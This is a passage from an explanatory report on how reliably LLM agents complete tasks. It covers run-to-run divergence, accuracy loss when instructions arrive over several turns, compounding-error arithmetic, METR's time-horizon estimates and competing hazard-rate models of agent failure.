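Actions diverge early too, though how early depends on the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models on tasks with a series of tool calls. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared ten runs by each of four models on 100 tasks. At the second step, pairs of runs still agreed 74% of the time for Claude but only 27% for Llama.

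An early split need not affect the result, since two runs can take different steps and still make the same edit. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agreement at the second step was almost useless for predicting whether the agent's most common final answer was right. It scored between 0.49 and 0.60, depending on the model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the final answers was a better predictor, scoring between 0.62 and 0.78.

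The Django example therefore illustrates how one token could decide a run, but it doesn't prove that this one did. The second run might have failed if the model had continued again from the same point. Settling this would require restarting the agent many times from each side of the split and comparing the success rates. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer trajectories to amplify the differences, which is plausible, but they did not vary the length of the tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that tasks with longer average paths had more distinct action sequences (a correlation of 0.51). Some of this correlation is automatic, because a longer sequence has more places to differ, and hard tasks may make paths both longer and more varied.

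A single answer goes through only the start of this process. All 1,000 Feynman answers would have been identical if they had stopped at 100 tokens. Longer answers do diverge, but no commands run while the model is writing them. In an agent's run, each step can turn a difference in wording into a difference in the facts available to the model.

### Randomness, ambiguity and planning

Token choice can't fully explain the gap between 78% and 36% on OSWorld. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues consider three sources of variation: randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plans. They altered each in turn and measured pass^3.

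To remove randomness from the model, they ran three smaller models at temperature 0 with the kind of fixed-order arithmetic that He describes. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. The runs still differed. OpenCUA now succeeded in 25.9% of single runs, so its pass^3 would have been 25.9% instead of 18.0% if its runs had been identical. Since the model's calculations were fixed, the remaining differences presumably came from outside the model, such as a window opening a moment later. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) likewise points out that small differences in what tools return can make trajectories diverge even when the model is deterministic.

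The experiments on larger models tested the other two sources and the effect of cosmetic changes to the environment. The table shows pass^3 in each condition.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Original tasks, cosmetic changes in two of the three runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
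| Clarified instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Cosmetic changes clearly hurt only Claude, even though they made no difference to what the task required.

Ambiguous instructions seem to be a larger source of variation. If a user asks for a chart "next to the table", an agent may put it on the right in one run and below in another, while the checker accepts only one position. Clarifying the instructions raised pass^3 by 12 points for GPT-5, 6 for Claude and under 3 for Kimi. However, the researchers used the checking scripts to write the clarifications, so the agents also got more information about what the checker accepts. That would raise success rates even for an agent that had always read the instructions the same way.

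Dividing pass^3 by the single-run success rate gives the chance that two more runs succeed after one has, which helps to separate the two effects. With clarification, this chance rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude, but fell from 70% to 69% for Kimi. Clarification therefore made GPT-5 and Claude both more successful and more consistent, while Kimi succeeded more often but was no more consistent. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* also found its largest drop in consistency on ambiguous tasks. It concludes that the wording of the task matters more than the choice of model, but this ranking is weakly supported because it compares two effect sizes on different scales.

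The evidence on planning is the weakest of the three. When the smaller models had to reuse one plan in every run, on top of deterministic decoding, Qwen's pass^3 returned to about its original level, OpenCUA's improved little, and UI-TARS-1.5's fell. Giving the larger models a plan based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but at first hurt Claude. These plans used information about which earlier runs had succeeded, so they could have helped by steering the agent towards the right method, even if they didn't make its runs more alike.

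The study doesn't break down the 42-point gap by source, and the sources probably overlap. An ambiguous instruction can make two plans almost equally likely, and a small random difference can then determine which one the agent follows.

### The same instruction in one message or several

The closest thing to a controlled comparison with single-turn use comes from chat. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of about 600 instructions, such as programming problems and database queries, into pieces. In one, the user asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user, played by another language model, first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one by one in later messages.

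They tested 15 models and repeated every conversation ten times. For each instruction, they defined a model's aptitude, or best-case ability, as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The table gives averages over six types of task, with scores out of 100. The average for all 15 models is calculated from their published results.

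| | Aptitude, one message | Unreliability, one message | Aptitude, several messages | Unreliability, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 49 | 59 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 14 | 71 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 13 | 71 | 50 |
| Average of 15 models | 76 | 24 | 65 | 50 |

When models received the instruction in pieces instead of in one message, their average performance fell by 39%. Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The 10th-percentile score fell from about 53 to 15 on average. Stronger models were much more reliable than weaker ones when they got the whole instruction at once, but that advantage nearly vanished when the instruction came in pieces.

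When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording doesn't explain the loss. The scoring even favored the longer conversations, because Laban and colleagues let a model answer after every message and counted its best attempt. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, already 49 with two, and 71 with eight.

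The temperature results are consistent with small differences growing over a run. With the whole instruction in one message, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the instruction was split across several messages, and the simulated user was also set to temperature 0, unreliability fell only from 35.8 points to 29.7. Laban and colleagues think a one-token difference in an early reply can set off a series of larger ones. They also found that models tended to guess at missing details, answer too soon and then keep the wrong answer, so an early mistake led to later ones.

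Their split between aptitude and unreliability needs careful reading, though, because four of the six task types are pass-or-fail. Suppose a model solves such a task in all ten runs with one message and in five of ten with several. Its aptitude stays at 100, because the 90th percentile is still a success, but its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, aptitude stays at 100 as long as two of the ten runs succeed. The measure therefore counts most declines in the success rate as a loss of reliability, which is reasonable if the question is whether the model can still do the task at all. But the 112% doesn't show that conversation adds instability beyond making success less likely.

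### Newer models

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. This is modest progress, given how greatly models improved on most other tests in that period.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the same method to systems that look up documents before they answer. They tested ten models, from the old GPT-4o-mini to OpenAI's recent 5.6 Luna, and ran each of 750 questions five times per setting. When the models received a question in pieces, answer quality fell by 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47%, while the quality of the best runs fell fairly little. Laban and colleagues found a much stronger version of the same pattern. Part of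 the loss came from the search, because searching with a fragment of a question can return the wrong documents.

Other replications suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task and the model. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) got worse when instructions came in pieces, but a model's rank on complete instructions didn't predict how much worse it got. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), models saw the possible answers to medical questions either all at once or one after another. Seeing them one after another lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points for GPT-5.2, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o and 29.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. But GPT-5.2 also became 29.5 points less likely to stick to a decision not to answer. These are changes in average behavior, so they don't show whether repeated runs became less alike.

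The loss also appears to come partly from behavior that models learn in training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to, among other things, withhold its answer while information was missing, and raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. A gain this large suggests that long exchanges don't inevitably lead to large errors.

### How far this applies to agents

An agent usually receives the whole instruction at the start, and most of what it reads later comes from tools. This can give it an advantage over a model in a split conversation, because a coding agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, whereas the simulated user mostly just supplied the next detail. More turns also don't lower performance by themselves. When Laban and colleagues had models translate a document a few sentences at a time, performance didn't drop, since each new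 piece left the earlier work intact. Their results probably apply best to agent tasks in which a late discovery changes the whole solution, such as tracking down an unfamiliar bug.

Task difficulty is a bigger obstacle to comparing the consistency of agents with that of single answers, because results vary little between runs when nearly all of them succeed. GPT-4.1 averaged 96.6% on the single-message programming tasks, so its run-to-run variance could be at most 0.033. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on real software issues, so its variance could be as high as 0.226, about seven times as much. Agents could therefore look far less consistent just because their tasks are harder.

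*ToolTurns* (2026) tested tool use in longer dialogues. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups, but the paper warns that this decline doesn't isolate the effect of depending on earlier turns. The follow-ups were different requests, and the model that judged the responses wasn't given the tool results from earlier in the dialogue, so it may have marked correctly reused information as unsupported.

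A fairer test would use the same software issues in both formats. In one, the model would get all the relevant files and write its fix in a single answer. In the other, it would find and change the files as an agent. Testers would repeat each task many times and compare sets of tasks on which the two formats had the same average success rate. The total variance would then be equal, so average difficulty could not explain any difference in the share of variance that comes from differences between runs. None of the studies described here makes that comparison.

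## How does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

If a task succeeds only when every step is right, an agent that gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, completes n steps with probability qⁿ. An agent that is right 98% of the time on each step therefore completes a 100-step task in 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its runs. It still averages 98 correct steps per run, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so its score would be high and steady if partial credit were given.

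| Success rate per step | Average partial credit | All 100 steps right | All 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 13% | Under 0.001% |
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99.9% adds less than two points to the partial-credit score, but it raises the success rate on the 100-step task from 13% to 90%. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can also complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

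### LeCun's compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in talks from 2023 to argue against the current design of language models. If each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e were 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be acceptable 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

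The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions: that errors are independent and that every error is fatal.

When errors aren't independent, the average success rate per step is a poor predictor of success on the whole task. An agent that gets every step wrong in one run out of fifty and every step right in the others averages 98% per step and completes the 100-step task 98% of the time. An agent that makes exactly two mistakes in every run also averages 98% per step, but it never completes the task. LeCun's formula gives 13% because it applies to errors that are independent and equally likely at every step. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, so more runs finish without any.

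The assumption that errors are fatal is even less realistic for agents. A coding agent that breaks a test can read the error message and edit the file again. If the agent in the example repaired half of its mistakes, its rate of unrepaired errors would be 1% per step and it would finish 37% of its runs. If it repaired nine in ten, it would finish 82%. LeCun's formula implies that an agent that writes 100,000 tokens per run and succeeds half the time makes only about one fatal error per 144,000 tokens. Agents visibly make mistakes far more often than that, so most of their mistakes cannot be fatal.

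The formula therefore holds if e is the rate of errors that the agent never repairs. Researchers have to estimate that rate from how success falls on longer tasks, because they cannot calculate it from a model's accuracy on single answers.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The number of steps is a poor measure because one agent might fix a bug in ten steps and another in fifty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

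METR's test consists mostly of automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at a task, but that 29% of the 228 tasks lack usable human times and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

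The agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In terms of the time t itself, this is the log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, or h divided by 4^(1/β). Because the curve has only two parameters, it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) therefore warned, in a January note on the limits of its method, that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, its 80% horizon can even fall, because the whole curve flattens.

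In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. GPT-5, released that August, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that relays METR's results. By November 2026 public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, measured on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

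A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take 27 hours for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for that long, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR excludes work that splits easily into pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

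METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, although many jobs need that level of reliability. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. The results would also be much more sensitive to the choice of curve and to broken tasks, since even a perfect agent would have no 99% horizon if 2% of the answer keys were faulty. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other, but that wouldn't show how long the higher-reliability horizons are today.

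### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed filling that gap with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which for an agent is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate is a constant, λ. The chance of getting through a short stretch of length Δt is then about 1 − λΔt, and the chance of getting through a whole task is the product of many such terms. As the stretches get shorter, the product approaches an exponential curve:

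S(t) = e^(−λt) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is the compounding formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. The result doesn't depend on how the task is divided, so six ten-minute subtasks carry the same total risk as one sixty-minute task.

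With this curve, one horizon determines all the others. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they first reached 50%. That is about six doublings, which would take a little under two years at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

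Ord argued for the exponential curve because it fitted METR's data roughly as well as the log-logistic, with one fewer parameter. Under that curve, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise, but GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 is further off. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, each of which the agent must pass, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

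Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People who attempted METR's tasks had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting failed subtasks, but he also pointed out that the data pooled people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the pooled curve would flatten because the weaker people would drop out of the successes first.

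### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's curve. It rises when k is above 1, as it does for machine parts that wear out, and falls when k is below 1. With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the length doubles.

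Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, conceded that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. He was persuaded because the fitted Weibull shape parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and can always fit at least as well. He puts the typical k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9. k hardly changed as models improved over the years. Their progress came from the scale parameter, which means that the hazard fell by about the same factor at every length.

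The formula for other horizons gains an exponent:

T_p = T₅₀ × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

Here is what the different shapes imply for an agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 25% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 35% | 20% |
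| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 41% | 31% |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard raises the chance of success on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. At k = 0.6, the agent has a fair chance at a job that would take a person a week, but its success rate drops below 99% on tasks longer than half a minute. The last row applies the human shape to the same 10-hour horizon and gives a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds. That is too short for any meaningful task, which suggests that the formula shouldn't be taken literally so far from the task lengths METR tested.

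METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ greatly at the ends. Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. For the 10-hour agent, that ratio would make the log-logistic horizon about 10 minutes if the Weibull horizon is half a minute. The ratio depends on how each curve fits the rest of the data, so it isn't always 20. For example, if both curves pass through 50% at 10 hours and 80% at 1.5 hours, the log-logistic 99% horizon is 69 seconds, just over twice the Weibull's.

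Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain, which seems right. A curve fitted around the 50% mark can't establish how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time, so a business that needs that reliability has to test the agent on short tasks of its own.

### Does the falling curve show that agents recover from mistakes?

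A k below 1 naturally suggests that something improves during a run. An agent might fail early if it misunderstands the task, but once it has learned how the code is organized and passed a few tests, it might notice and fix its mistakes. The title of Ord's second essay describes the hazard as declining "as a Task Goes On."

METR's data don't directly show how the risk of failure changes during a task, such as between minute 5 and minute 50. Each task has one length, and METR records only whether the agent completed it, so the curve compares short tasks with other, longer tasks.

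A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same falling curve even if agents never recover from mistakes. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
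| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25% |

The average drops by 27% over the first hour. Between 8 and 16 hours it drops by 30% of its 8-hour value, or only about 4% an hour. The decline slows because the hard tasks contribute almost nothing to the successes at 8 hours and beyond, so the curve there follows the easy tasks alone. An analyst who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that the hazard falls steeply. In his first essay, Ord raised the possibility that this happens with agents, but he doesn't return to it in his second.

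METR's repeated runs show that its tasks do differ in difficulty. GPT-5 attempted each task six times. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of them. Around its horizon, GPT-5 was therefore closer to agent A, which always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others, than to agent B, which has an even chance on every task. If GPT-5 averaged 50% on these tasks, differences between runs of the same task made up between 22% and 40% of the total variance, and differences between tasks made up the rest.

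Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If every run were an independent draw from the fitted success curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures. The actual share was 83%.

If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, the 50% mostly reflects uncertainty about whether a given two-hour task is one the agent usually completes or one it usually fails. A developer who sees the agent succeed at a particular two-hour task can therefore expect it to succeed again far more than half the time. If it has failed the task four times, a fifth attempt is unlikely to work.

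Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with a fitted shape below 1, and any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from tasks in which the hazard rises throughout. In Zhao's model, where tasks share one hazard shape but differ in difficulty, the fitted shape is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. If the fitted shape k is 0.6, for example, the shape within tasks could be 0.6, 1 or 2, because each would produce exactly the same curve with the right mix of difficulties.

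### Using repeated runs to separate the explanations

Running the same task more than once gives information that the curve does not. Suppose a task's hazard is constant at λ, so one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds at a task of length 2t with the same hazard. These two probabilities are equal for every λ, so their averages over any mix of easy and hard tasks are also equal, provided the mix is the same at every length. Under these assumptions, pass^2 at two hours must equal pass@1 at four hours.

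If the hazard falls during a task, the second half of a four-hour task carries less risk than the first, so four hours carry less than twice the risk of two. Pass^2 at two hours should then match pass@1 at some length beyond four hours. If the hazard rises, they should match at a length below four hours. In Zhao's model, the matching length is exactly 2^(1/k) times two hours.

GPT-5's results allow a rough check of whether hazards are constant. If GPT-5 averaged 50% on tasks near its horizon, the mix of unanimous and divided results implies a pass^2 of about 40% to 44% on those tasks. With constant hazards, its pass@1 on tasks twice as long would be the same. The fitted curves put that pass@1 lower, at 32% to 36%, depending on whether the steepness comes from Zhao's fit or from METR's original 50% and 80% figures. Pass@1 therefore falls to the pass^2 level before task length doubles, which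 suggests that the hazard rises.

Zhao's full analysis covers METR's two public data releases, with 170 and 228 tasks. The 95% interval did not support a falling hazard in any of several hundred combinations of models and analysis choices. It supported a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. Zhao also cites fits by Merlet Echavarría, in which the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. Constant hazards would make it four times shorter.

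The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than those counts suggest. Runs started at the same time might share a fault, such as a server problem, which would make their results agree too often. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, three of the five leading models that could be tested in the newer release still showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten did. Zhao also did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The tests more consistently found no sign of a falling hazard, but that does not rule one out.

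All of this also assumes that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same length. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and tested it with chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous result. The model got a starting number and lists of numbers to multiply by and add, and had to write out every intermediate value. The 24-step version was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version.

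Two models were less likely to get the early steps of a task right when more steps followed. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. The drop was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when another 48 followed. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b, even though they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt.

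So a long task can be riskier from its first step, which looks exactly like a rising hazard when the only data are final results. Zhao shows that no analysis of such data can distinguish the two, unless longer tasks are easier in some respect. The arithmetic chains aren't agent tasks, and METR's long tasks may not have harder openings. But neither Ord's falling hazard nor Zhao's rising one has been established as what happens during an agent's run.

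Benchmark designers could settle the question with little extra work by building long and short versions of tasks with the same opening and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point. A benchmark that already repeats runs would need only those two additions.

### How solid are the horizons?

Even the 50% horizon, the easiest to estimate, has become hard to estimate precisely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update of the test, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. With the new tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR, where Cotra works, has marked all measurements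 above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. The higher figures from November are based on newer tasks.

As agents fail fewer of the test tasks, estimates of their 50% horizons depend more on the statistical method. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

Estimates at 80% are even more fragile. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four statistical models to the same data. The models fit equally well and agreed about the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Moss also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which gives "80% horizon" two possible meanings. It could be the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts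 across all tasks of that length, including unusually hard ones. The second is about a tenth as long, because some tasks of any length are nearly impossible for the agent. The first meaning better fits a company whose work is narrow and familiar, while the second better fits one that accepts whatever its customers send.

In a reanalysis published in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned the time scale. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, although it rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than a version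 of METR's model on all twelve measures, mostly because its predictions were more accurate for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The estimates for today's best models barely change, but the flat stretch makes it harder to extrapolate to high reliability. For an agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model puts the 99% horizon at 9 minutes, in the middle of the region where length is least useful for predicting difficulty. If a 3-minute task is about as hard as a 25-minute one, a handful of tasks could shift an agent's 99% horizon to almost anywhere between those lengths. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than the present ones may not follow the same line either.

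The human times are another weak point, because METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons in late November with the uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that some professionals fail is longer than the average successful time. If the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

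The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate, so the trend can be much more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. The trend would be less trustworthy if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because the human times for the longest tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

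## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

An agent acts on its own earlier output, so a mistake such as editing the wrong file to fix a login bug can do harm in two ways. It can carry into later steps, as a wrong subtotal carries into the total, and it can make new mistakes more likely.

Transcripts of ordinary runs are weak evidence on whether one mistake makes the next more likely, because mistakes also cluster on hard tasks. In a run with ten errors, the first may have caused the other nine, or the task may have been too difficult. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to insert a mistake into a run and compare the result with the same run without it.

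### The bound from imitation learning

The theory of this problem is older than today's language models. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, such as a good driver's steering in a racing game. Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how badly such a copy can do, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as:

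J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs at most 1. The learner's error rate, ε, is the probability that it chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert encountered.

The number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the task's length because a mistake can take the learner into situations it has never seen. A driver who always stays in the middle of the track gives no examples of how to get back from the edge. In the worst case, the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Since that mistake can come at any point, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly εT²/2, where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 and about 19 in a task of 200.

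In some problems, one mistake does make the next more likely. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which the learner predicts from its own earlier outputs instead of the correct ones it saw in training. With a 1% error rate in training, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100, compared with one if errors were independent.

The cost grows only linearly if the learner has a low error rate in the situations that it gets itself into, and if its mistakes are recoverable:

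J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Now ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, an error rate of 0.1% adds at most 0.3 to the total cost of a 100-step task and 0.6 to that of a 200-step task.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training method that aims for this. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

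Training a model on its own mistakes helps little if nobody could undo them, because u can then be as large as T and the bound becomes quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, even methods that can query the expert cannot improve on plain copying. For an agent, a bad edit to code under version control has a small u, while deleting a production database without a backup has a very large u.

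Language models learn much of what they know by imitation, predicting the next token of existing text, so the theory gives a reason to expect their errors to snowball. But the bound is an upper limit and doesn't predict how much a given model's errors will snowball.

### A task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in language models with a task simple enough to rule out most other causes of failure. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. If the next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total falls to −39.

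The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so the task tests only execution, which means carrying out a known plan correctly. The main experiment used one word per turn and seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs before turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

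Models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly over many turns when they did each task separately. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Planting errors in the history

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Each mistake therefore counted only once, so the decline reflects new mistakes.

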